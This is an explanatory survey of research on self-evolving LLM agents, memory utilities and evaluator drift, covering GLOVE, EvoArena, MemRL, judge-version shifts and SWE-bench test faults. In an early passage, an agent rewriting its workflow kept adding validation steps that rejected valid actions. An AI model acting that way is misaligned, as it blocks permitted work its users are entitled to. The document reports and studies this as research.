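In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their own workflows, skills, memories or weights as they gain experience, and retest them on earlier tasks. They call it "capability erosion" when an update made for new tasks raises the agent's expected loss on earlier ones.

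In one experiment, an agent started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and repeatedly revised it to solve complex ones. Afterwards it solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the complex ones. A version that had to preserve the original workflow's core behaviour solved 52.8% of the simple tasks and 33.4% of the complex ones. The unrestricted agent had kept adding validation steps, which could reject valid actions.

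In another experiment, an agent with a skill library of limited size trained on algebra, then geometry, then number theory. When the library was full, the agent deleted its least-used skills, which were often from earlier subjects. Its final algebra score was 82.6%. A version that merged similar skills and protected those with high past utility scored 84.4%. For external memories, protecting entries with a reliable record reduced the average retention gap from 2.3% to 0.7%.

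These figures compare two versions of an agent after the tasks changed, so they measure the benefit of protection rather than the total loss. For algebra, Yu and colleagues also plot the unprotected agent's score over time, and it falls steadily.

Their mathematical account considers a small update of size eta in the direction g that most improves the new tasks. If the agent was already at its best on the old tasks, its loss on them rises by about

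(eta²/2) × gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply the old-task loss curves in each direction. The damage is large only if the update moves along directions that the old tasks depend on. This describes weights well, because they change smoothly. An agent either keeps a memory entry or deletes it, so for memories the formula is only an analogy.

Deleting entries that the agent has not used recently helped while Xiong and colleagues' medical agent moved from one cluster to the next, but it hurt when Yu and colleagues tested earlier subjects again. Whether deletion is a good rule therefore depends on whether old tasks come back.

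### The same task with different consequences

In the experiments in *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), the task stays the same but the way the environment responds changes. Each memory entry records a situation, an action and its outcome. Entries have no learned utility, although in one condition the prompt also lists the best score that each remembered move can lead to.

The agents built their memories in a source environment and then continued with the same task after two successive changes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, clicking "Buy Now" led to an advertising page with several buttons. Only one button completed the purchase, and the researchers changed which one. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and the researchers moved the holes. In MountainCar, they weakened the car's engine.

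The experiment compared plain retrieval with three memory designs. MemoryBank gradually reduces the weight of old entries, Voyager refines its entries with feedback, and Generative Agents draws general lessons from entries as it retrieves them. Each design ran with and without GLOVE, a module that checks memories against new outcomes. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates in per cent over 20 rounds in the source environment, 20 after the first change and 20 after the second.

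| Memory | WebShop | WebShop with GLOVE | FrozenLake | FrozenLake with GLOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 5, 0 | – | 0, 5, 0 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 85, 95 | 85, 0, 0 | 80, 75, 80 |
| MemoryBank | 85, 20, 20 | 100, 90, 85 | 80, 0, 45 | 80, 70, 65 |
| Voyager | 85, 0, 0 | 80, 90, 95 | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 85, 75 |
| Generative Agents | 80, 0, 0 | 75, 95, 95 | 80, 15, 0 | 80, 80, 85 |

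Without GLOVE, most of the memories lost their entire benefit. Whether an outdated memory is worse than none depends on what the base model can do alone. GPT-4o without memory solved only 5% of the WebShop tasks after the first change, so outdated entries could lower its success rate by at most 5 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B solved 50% of them without memory but none with plain retrieval, so the old entries kept it from finding solutions it could find alone.

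Some old memories remained useful. In MountainCar, GPT-4o with plain retrieval still succeeded 90% of the time after the second change, compared with 55% without memory. The car presumably still had to swing back and forth, but with a weaker engine.

When Yin and Du gave the agent more context by putting a complete successful WebShop attempt into every prompt, success rose to 95% in the source environment but was still 0% after both changes.

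#### Changes that show only in the reward

In a separate condition, the researchers changed the rewards without changing anything visible. The WebShop agent had to choose a product in a "warm color", which at first meant yellow and later red. GPT-4o's score fell from 100 to 75 with plain retrieval and from 98.8 to 75 with Voyager. It scored 87.5 without memory after the change, so both kinds of memory were now lowering its score. GLOVE raised the two scores to 93.8 and 98.8, but left the score with Generative Agents at 75.

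In FrozenLake, the researchers swapped the rewards of two goals, so the goal that had been better now gave half the reward. After the swap, GPT-4o's score rose from 47.5 to 50 with plain retrieval and from 35 to 97.5 with GLOVE. The agent had not reliably found the better goal even before the swap, so part of the gain must come from extra exploration rather than corrected memories. GLOVE did not help Qwen3-30B, whose score fell from 90 to 50 with plain retrieval and from 85 to 50 with GLOVE.

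In a published example from this condition, the prompt listed two remembered moves, one leading to a best score of 0.5 and the other to 1.0. After the swap, GLOVE corrected the 1.0 to 0.5. Neither move was then listed as leading to a full score, so the agent began exploring and eventually reached the goal that now gave a reward of 1. MemRL would not react this way, because it ranks entries by z-scores and takes the top few no matter how low their utilities are.

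Yin and Du point out that every method of this kind needs some evidence. If neither the outcomes nor the feedback changes, an agent that learns from experience cannot tell that anything is different.

### How GLOVE re-tests a memory

After each action, GLOVE looks up earlier records of the same action in a matching situation and calculates how often they had the same outcome. If that frequency is below a threshold, the outcome counts as surprising. GLOVE starts a check only after a set number of surprises in a row for that situation and action, and an unsurprising outcome resets the count.

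The test is reliable only with enough records. If the environment has not changed and memory holds n independent records, then with probability 1 − delta the observed frequency of an outcome is within

√(ln(2/delta) / (2n))

of its true probability. With delta at 0.05, this margin is 0.30 for 20 records and 0.10 for 200. If an action always has the same outcome, a single record is enough.

The surprise test also misses some changes entirely, because it reacts only to outcomes that used to be rare. Suppose an action's success rate falls from 50% to 10%. Failure was already common in memory, so no run of failures counts as surprising.

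Once a check starts, GLOVE repeats the action k times from the same situation to estimate how the environment now responds. For K possible outcomes, Yin and Du prove that

k ≥ 2 × (K ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon²

repetitions are enough to keep the total error, summed over the outcomes, within epsilon with probability 1 − delta. To estimate a success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 220 repetitions. To estimate it to within 0.25, it gives 36. One is enough if the outcome is always the same, as on the FrozenLake maps used for the comparison with simpler rules. An agent whose attempts take several minutes and succeed 70% of the time could rarely afford the number that the guarantee requires.

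GLOVE then deletes all the old matching records at once and stores the new outcomes, whereas MemRL updates gradually.

In WebShop, GLOVE's verification roughly doubled the number of interactions after the first change, from 128 to 254 with MemoryBank, and tripled it after the second, from 136 to 419. Before any change, it added only 2 interactions to 116. The number of verification steps also depends on how strictly GLOVE matches situations. When it ignored product attributes such as colour and size, it treated normal differences between products as surprises and used 38.8 verification steps per episode. When it used some of the attributes, it needed 1.5 steps, and the average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.68.

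GLOVE can also make an agent worse. After the first FrozenLake change, Grok-3 with Voyager succeeded 95% of the time without GLOVE and 70% with it. Yin and Du suggest that strong models could already handle this mild change, so the extra checks only disrupted them. They also found that small models often failed to use the corrected records.

### A safe move that the agent never retried

A simpler way to adapt is to replace old outcomes with new ones as they arrive. Yin and Du compared GLOVE with six such rules in FrozenLake, using Qwen3-30B. In one test, each method played 20 episodes after each change. In another, each method had 310 interactions in total after the first change. GLOVE used 30 of them for checks, while the simpler rules could use all 310 for the task.

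| Rule | Solved after first change | Solved after second change | Solved within 310 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the latest outcome | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| Keep the latest three | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| Use outcome frequencies from the latest five | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
| Weight recent outcomes more | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 |
| Reset when a change detector (Page-Hinkley) signals | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
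| Clear the whole memory every 30 steps | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 18 |
| GLOVE | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 31 |

The first change put a hole below one of the squares on the agent's path. The agent recorded that moving down led into a hole and stopped doing it. The second change made the move safe again, but the agent that kept only the latest outcome never chose that move in 381 actions, so it never recorded the outcome that would have corrected its memory.

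Keeping only the latest outcome is equivalent to a step size of 1, the fastest possible update. It still failed because undervalued entries were locked out, so no new outcomes arrived to correct them. The recency-weighted rule failed for the same reason, since it measured an outcome's age by the number of observations that came after it, and there were none.

Clearing the whole memory made the agent try the move again, but it also removed records that were still correct. With this rule, the agent solved only 5 episodes after the first change, compared with 12 to 16 with most of the other rules.

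After the first change, plain retrieval and the same memory with GLOVE both succeeded 80% of the time. After the second change, plain retrieval never succeeded in ten paired runs, while the memory with GLOVE succeeded 75% of the time in every run. The experiment shows that an agent can escape this kind of lockout, but it is not clear how GLOVE reached the avoided move. Yin and Du write that it targets suspect records even when the agent avoids the action. Their published algorithm, however, repeats only the action that the agent has just taken.

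They also ran a small comparison with agents that do learn value estimates. Dyna-Q updates action values from real experience and from simulated practice on a learned model of the environment, and Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time. After a large map change, Dyna-Q went from 20% to 27% success, Dyna-Q+ fell from 52% to 21%, and GLOVE stayed at 80%. Results for both Dyna agents varied widely between runs. Dyna-Q's low score before the change also suggests it had not learned the first map well, so the comparison provides little evidence about how fast stored values recover.

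### When the agent cannot repeat an action

An agent should not repeat some actions, such as sending a payment, just to check whether a memory is still correct. For these actions, GLOVE has a variant that hides the contradicted records from retrieval and puts the situation and action on a waiting list. It then collects evidence from later encounters, passive observation, sandbox tests or delayed feedback. Once it has enough, it replaces the old records as usual.

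In FrozenLake, this variant took until episode 32 to recover from the first change and until episode 54 to recover from the second, compared with episodes 26 and 45 when GLOVE could repeat actions. The delay could be much longer elsewhere, because hiding a record may make the agent less likely to take the action that would supply the missing evidence. Yin and Du acknowledge that replacement records may stay incomplete when safe feedback is rare.

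They also tried the variant on a small robot that had to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. After they swapped the blue and green blocks, a robot with a fixed memory kept going to the old location. The robot with GLOVE saw the green block there, revised its memory and found the blue one. It did not react to small movements of the block or to an extra obstacle in a corridor. The robot still relied on a map prepared in advance, and its memory held only object locations.

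### Agents across versions of one environment

Real environments often change many times, and old versions may remain in use. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of tasks in which the environment changes from one version to the next. In one chain of terminal tasks, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, while the deployment method, file path, permissions and branch rules change. Other chains follow the development of 12 software projects or the changing preferences of simulated users.

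The researchers also tested EvoMem, which adds a log of revisions to an agent's memory. Each entry contains the old content, the new content, the reason for the change and the evidence. The table shows averages over eight base models.

| Tasks | Single steps | Single steps with EvoMem | Chains | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
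| User preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

For terminal tasks and preferences, a chain counts only if the agent solves every step. For software, the chain score is the share of steps the agent solves before its first failure.

Chain scores would be low even without change, though Xu and colleagues interpret them as a sign that agents struggle with it. If an agent had an independent 43.6% chance of solving each terminal version, it would complete only 1.6% of five-step chains. The actual figure of 21.5% means successes are concentrated in certain chains, probably because some tasks are easier than others. The step averages also include the original versions, so they do not show how much the changes reduced success.

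EvoMem's gains are small for single steps and larger for chains. In software tasks with three of the models, it also reduced the share of cases in which the agent broke a working feature, from 9.1% to 6.3%. The log holds text and no utilities, but the reason for keeping it applies to utilities too. If an agent replaces a value of 0.9 with 0.3 after an update, it loses the information that the entry still works for customers on the old version.

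A single changed fact can make an agent fail a task when its memory holds both the old and new versions. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, told agents a fact, revised it in a later session and then set a task that required the latest version. A GPT-4.1 mini agent that retrieved past sessions by embedding similarity solved 70% of these tasks in customer support, 35% in IT operations and 45% in personal assistance. With a fact store that overwrites old values, it solved 95%, 75% and 100%. Similarity search returned both the old and new values without showing which was more recent. Combining the two methods performed worse than the fact store alone, because retrieval brought back the outdated values.

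The similarity-based memory returned the correct value in 55 of these tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A utility that MemRL learned in such a setting would reflect both whether the entry is right and how often the model follows it.

#### Recovery as a separate measure

Accuracy before a change is a poor predictor of recovery after it. In the FrozenLake comparison, all seven methods solved 20 of 20 episodes in the source environment, but after the second change the number solved ranged from 0 to 15.

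*ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring recovery directly with Recovery@T, a score for performance after a shift. The benchmark divides two existing tests of long-term conversational memory, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Long, into segments with shifts between them. It then ranks memory methods separately by accuracy over the whole run and by recovery.

On LoCoMo, the two rankings of word-matching methods had a correlation of −0.30 and an inversion rate of 0.60 when an interruption caused the shift. On HaluMem-Long, the correlation was 0.02 and the inversion rate 0.50, so accuracy over the whole run gave almost no indication of which methods would recover well. These results concern retrieving text from conversations and do not show how quickly a stored utility recovers. However, a developer who chose MemRL's step size by its average score on fixed tasks could similarly end up with one that recovers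 poorly after a change.

### A new base model reads old entries

Stored utilities remain in place when a developer replaces the base model. In the MemRL paper, Zhang and colleagues tested such a replacement by giving three other models the unchanged memory that Gemini 3 Pro had built in ten passes through Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Without memory | With Gemini 3 Pro's memory |
|---|---|---|
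| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 35.4% | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memory holds problem-solving patterns that do not depend on the model, and that its learned utilities carry over as well. The test supports the claim about utilities only weakly, because it did not include the same entries with their utilities removed or reset. The gain could therefore come entirely from the entries' text.

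It also doesn't show that the text contains general patterns. The models answered the same questions that Gemini 3 Pro had used to build the memory, and the paper attributes the gain on this benchmark to memorised solutions. Without memory, Qwen3-235B scored less than half as much as the other models, but with memory it came within about five points of them. Memorised solutions would explain this, because almost any model can copy a stored solution, while the usefulness of advice on how to edit a configuration file depends more on how well the model carries it out.

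A better test would run the new model on new tasks with the same entries under three conditions: the old utilities, utilities reset to a common value, and utilities relearned from the new model's own attempts. If the old utilities transfer to the new model, it should perform better with them than with the reset ones and about as well as with the relearned ones.

Mishra and Mishra's experiment shows that how well a memory system works can depend on the model using it. They kept the memory system the same and changed only the model. On tasks with a revised fact, success rates across models ranged from 30% to 95% with similarity-based retrieval and from 70% to 100% with memories that overwrite old information. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since repeated runs differed by up to 45 percentage points and two of the three models had only one run. The memories stored facts without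 utilities, but if models differ this much in how they handle conflicting entries, the reward an entry earned with one model may poorly predict what it will earn with another.

An upgrade can also make an entry useless without changing its stored utility. Suppose the old model solved a kind of task 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a certain entry. The new model solves 85% alone but only 80% with the entry, because the old advice leads it to a clumsier method. Rewards with the entry still average 0.8, so the stored utility stays at 0.8, but the entry's marginal utility, the difference it makes, has fallen from +0.4 to −0.05. To detect this, the agent would have to try some of these tasks without the entry.

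A better model can disturb the ranking of entries too. Suppose two entries have a correct utility of 0.5, and the new model raises the true value of each to 0.8. If alpha is 0.3 and the agent uses one entry five times after the upgrade, that entry's utility rises to an expected 0.75, while the other's stays at 0.5 until the agent uses it. The agent then prefers the first entry only because it happened to use that one first.

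## When the evaluator changes its standard

An agent can do the same work on the same task and earn a different reward because the evaluator has changed. A developer may replace the judge model, fix a faulty test or rewrite the grading instructions, and human graders may change their expectations. All of these change the reward factor of stored utilities, even though the entries help the agent as much as before.

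A model judge can change without the developer's knowledge. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that providers may update or retire a model without notice, and they recommend regularly rechecking such judges against human labels.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a model judge as a measuring instrument. They write the score it gives to an item x as

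score = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset added to every total, and g converts the total into a score, with higher totals always getting higher scores. A new version of the judge can differ in any of the three.

| What changes | Effect on scores | Repair |
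|---|---|---|
| Origin (the offset b) | All scores move up or down together and the order stays the same | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order (the weights w) | Some items trade places | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution (g becomes nearly flat) | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

To see which changes occur in practice, the researchers replaced judges within three families of open-weight models, keeping the instructions and settings the same. They registered their analyses in advance. The judges scored research proposals from a fixed pool of 348, which were derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Each came with human reviewers' scores and a list of flaws. The researchers used 48 of the proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, as an anchor set, a fixed set of items with known human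 labels for comparing evaluators.

The table gives the mean shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. "Separation" is how far apart the judge scored the sound and flawed anchors. Kendall's tau measures how well two judges agree on order. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| New judge | Mean shift outside the anchor set | Separation, old to new | Tau, old against new | Top 30% replaced |
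|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

Qwen's change comes closest to a constant shift in all scores. The new version was about 0.3 SD more lenient on both the anchors and the other proposals. That is roughly half a point, and the old anchor scores ranged from 3 to 8.

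Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also agreed most closely with the reviewers' soundness scores, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A replacement can therefore be a better judge and still make old scores unusable for ranking.

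The new version of Mistral no longer distinguished between most proposals, giving 93% of those outside the anchor set the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so at least 23 of every 30 proposals in its top 30% were there only because of how the researchers broke ties. Selecting 30% of the proposals at random would replace 70% of the old top 30% on average, not far above the observed 59%.

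Some of this turnover is noise, since the judges' answers involve random sampling. When the old Mistral judge scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

The Mistral failure would be easy to miss in the judge's written output. The judge still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores. On a set of 48 code-review items, the same version's scores did not collapse, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor. A developer therefore has to test a new judge with the tasks and prompt that will be used in deployment.

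Newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of models served through an API. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than the smaller one.

#### Supplying the same facts

If the gap arises because the new judge knows more about the subject, giving both versions the same facts should close it. Zhang and Yang tried this with the Qwen and Gemma judges on 128 proposals. The facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Packets of irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so this small change probably came from the format of the prompt.

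Short lists of each proposal's defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but the effect did not appear in a planned repetition with Mistral. Another language model wrote both the facts and the defect lists. By a rough word-matching measure, the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers identified, and the defect lists about 29%. Evidence written by experts might work better, but nobody has tested it here.

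#### Choosing the repair

Zhang and Yang propose scoring an anchor set with both the old and new judges before the new one is used, which takes about 200 calls. The developer should not use the new judge if more than half its scores fall on one value or if its separation is below 0.30. If the two judges agree with each other on how to order the items less than each agrees with itself when repeated, the old items need rescoring. If neither problem appears but the judges' accept-or-reject decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors, calibration is enough.

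Read strictly, this test means that even Qwen would need rescoring, because its tau of 0.61 between versions is below the 0.70 and 0.68 that the old and new versions reached when each was compared with itself. So none of the three families shows a pure change of origin. The two API pairs provide only a partial check, because Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for separation and decisions in advance but not the threshold for order.

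With GPT-5.5, the two versions made different accept-or-reject decisions on 33% of the 220 proposals tested outside the anchor set when their scores were not calibrated. Calibration reduced this to 19%. It did not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it preserves their order.

### What accuracy does not show

In an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether newer or larger judges are more accurate by comparing their judgments with human labels on four datasets. In three of the datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the fourth it assigns a grade on a three-level scale. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

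Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, only two showed a significant gain in accuracy after correction for multiple tests. Both compared the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter version, which raised accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. The judges also still favoured answers in a particular position. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

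Both studies find that a newer judge is not automatically better, but they measure different things. Two judges that are each right on 70% of comparisons can still disagree on as many as 60% of them if they make their mistakes on different items. Those disagreements matter for a stored utility because an entry's rewards come from the particular tasks on which the agent used it. Utilities learned under one MiniMax release therefore may not remain correct under the next, even though the measured accuracy barely changed.

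Taking several votes from the same judge doesn't solve the problem either. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, Yang, Hou and Yang found that a majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat the same errors. Averaging can reduce random noise in a reward, but it leaves the judge's standard unchanged.

### Two scales in one memory

Even if an evaluator only shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking of stored utilities in an agent's memory can change, because the update rule updates only the entries that the agent uses.

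Suppose rewards are scores from 0 to 1 and a new judge scores every attempt 0.1 higher. Entry A has a utility of 0.60 and entry B has 0.65, both correct under the old judge. Under the new judge the correct values are 0.70 and 0.75, so B is still better. But requests after the change happen to resemble A's original task more closely than B's, so the agent uses A and not B. With alpha at 0.3, the expected stored values change as follows.

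| Uses of A after the change | Stored value of A | Stored value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.650 |

After two uses, A ranks above B on utility, although A has not improved. The memory now holds values on two scales, and the difference favours whatever the agent has used recently. More generally, if the judge becomes more lenient by c, an entry in use overtakes an unused entry that is better by d once

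c × (1 − (1 − alpha)^n) > d

where n is the number of uses since the change. Every advantage smaller than c can eventually disappear in this way. B is then undervalued, and as with other undervalued entries, the agent may never collect the rewards that would correct it.

A stricter judge causes less lasting trouble, because falling values lead the agent to try other entries. Suppose A starts at 0.70 and B at 0.65, and the new judge scores every attempt 0.1 lower. After two uses, A's expected value falls to 0.649, just below B's, so the agent tries B. One use lowers B to 0.62, and the agent returns to A. Three more uses bring A to 0.617, so the agent tries B again, which lowers it to 0.599. The agent then stays with A, whose expected value approaches the correct 0.60. The better entry ranks first, although B's value remains about 0.05 too high.

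MemRL's z-scores cancel a shift that raises the values of all the candidates for a task by the same amount, but they don't remove the problem here because only A's value has shifted.

Nor can the operator repair the memory by adding 0.1 to every utility, since the entries in use have already absorbed part of the change. The right correction for an entry used n times since the change is

0.1 × (1 − alpha)^n

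B therefore needs the full 0.1, while A needs 0.049 after two uses and almost nothing after ten. To apply this, the system must record when the judge changed and how many updates each entry has received since.

#### Rewards of pass or fail

The correction also assumes that the change raises every entry's expected reward equally. This is rarely true if the judge's score is converted into a pass or fail before the agent learns from it. Suppose an attempt passes if it scores at least 6 out of 10. Attempts with one entry always score 5.5, so its pass rate is 0%. Attempts with another score 8 half the time and 3 the other half, so its pass rate is 50%.

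If the judge now gives every attempt one more point, the first entry's attempts score 6.5 and all of them pass. The second entry's attempts score 9 or 4, so its pass rate remains 50%. Adding the same amount to every score has reversed the order of the two utilities. A developer can avoid this by calibrating the scores before converting them to passes and fails. Old attempts can be recalibrated only if the system has kept their raw scores, because a stored utility contains only a weighted average.

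### When no rescaling can help

If the new judge weighs its criteria differently, no conversion of the old values gives the right ranking. Suppose the old judge grades code 80% on correctness and 20% on brevity, and the new one weighs them equally. The table shows the average assessments for attempts made with each of three entries.

| Entry | Correctness | Brevity | Value under the old judge | Value under the new judge |
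|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.825 |

X was better than Y and is now worse, so a conversion that preserves the order of the old values will wrongly keep X above Y. A more complicated conversion also fails, because X and Z had the same old value of 0.78 and now need different ones, and a formula based only on the old value gives both the same result. Calculating the new values would require information about correctness and brevity that the memory has lost.

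Zhang and Yang prove the general result for their model. If the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and the items are varied enough, the two versions will always order some pairs the same way and others in opposite ways. Any conversion that preserves the order of every pair, or reverses the order of every pair, will therefore get some pairs wrong.

Their data fit this account, though more clearly for Gemma than for Qwen. The best straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. For Gemma, most of that variation was real, since a proposal's movement correlated at 0.81 between two rounds of scoring. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so much of the unexplained variation was noise.

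The remaining repair is to have the new judge rescore the old attempts. This requires full records of the attempts, and MemRL's entries contain only summaries. If the system has kept full records, it can rescore only the last ten attempts for each entry. With alpha at 0.3, the last ten rewards carry about 97% of the weight in a stored utility, so the result would be close to the utility the entry would have had if the new judge had scored every attempt.

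Rescoring does not help if the new judge no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Suppose it gives every attempt 0.7, and two entries start with utilities of 0.9 and 0.5. After ten uses each, their expected values are 0.706 and 0.694. The order is still right, but a single stray reward of 0.8 for the second entry would reverse it. MemRL's z-scores make this worse because they scale small differences to the same size as large ones. With only these two candidates, the z-scores are the same for 0.706 and 0.694 as for 0.9 and 0.5. Utility therefore counts as much as before in the ranking, even when it is almost entirely noise.

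Each update from such a judge also erases some of what the agent learned from the previous judge. An operator who notices the failure should stop the updates at once, because the old utilities may still be a better guide than anything the new judge can provide.

### People whose criteria change as they grade

Developers often check a model judge against human graders, but human standards change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers grade a language model's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets, using a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks.

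Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while they graded, which the paper calls "criteria drift". They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant knowingly gave bad grades to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades.

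The first kind of drift gives weight to a new criterion, so it can change how outputs rank. The second is closer to moving the zero point of the scale, although it raises the scores of only those outputs that the old rule would have failed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A learning agent's own progress can therefore change the standard. As the agent stops making one kind of mistake, graders see different outputs and may start to notice different faults.

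The study was small and lasted about an hour per person. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, but it raises the question of whether they had changed their minds or only fitted their criteria to the examples in front of them. If it was the latter, the criteria may change again with the next batch, and utilities learned from one batch would be a poor guide to the next.

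In a later experiment, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, which the researchers were not told, so that the experiment could measure how much ratings of an unchanged item move. The idea's average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant, but individual ratings moved much more. A single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

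The relative importance researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable. In the terms used for model judges, the study found noise and perhaps a small change of origin, but no sign of a change of order. This result differs from that for the nine developers, possibly because the researchers received a fixed list of eight criteria.

Zhang, Wang and Chen also tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That correction is uncertain because the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The tuning may have helped a little, but its effect can't be distinguished from a change in the raters with these data.

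Graders can also start to favour features that are easy to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers over three rounds tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. An agent learning from such grades would raise the utility of entries that lead to long answers with many references.

### Tests that reject correct work

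A test suite can apply the wrong standard, and its maintainers may later correct it. Until they do, the same code gets the same result every time, so a test suite seems more stable than a person or a model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, is a well-studied case.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors.

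The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only a particular implementation could pass. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

A faulty test does not by itself violate stationarity. If it always rejects the same correct work, the utility settles at a steady but misleading value. An entry that leads to correct code 90% of the time would have a utility of about 0.6 if the tests wrongly rejected a third of that code. Stationarity fails when someone repairs the tests. The entry's expected reward then rises to 0.9, while entries that the fault had not affected stay the same, so the order of entries by expected reward changes. Entries that the agent had stopped using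 because of the fault keep their low stored utilities.

Faulty tests can also reward the wrong knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which helped it guess an unstated requirement. A memory entry that recorded the name `get_annotation` would likewise have a high utility under the old test and lose its advantage once the test accepted other names.

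Tests can be too lenient as well. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers of three of SWE-bench's 12 software projects to review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests. If a team switched its reward from test results to maintainers' decisions, the same work would earn less reward. Entries that produce working but untidy code would probably lose the most.

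A replacement benchmark may also have faults. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company later found faults in about 30% of the benchmark's tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

### Revised written standards

Model judges and human graders often work from a written standard, which its authors may revise. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also retired much of the detailed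 style guidance and changed some default behaviours.

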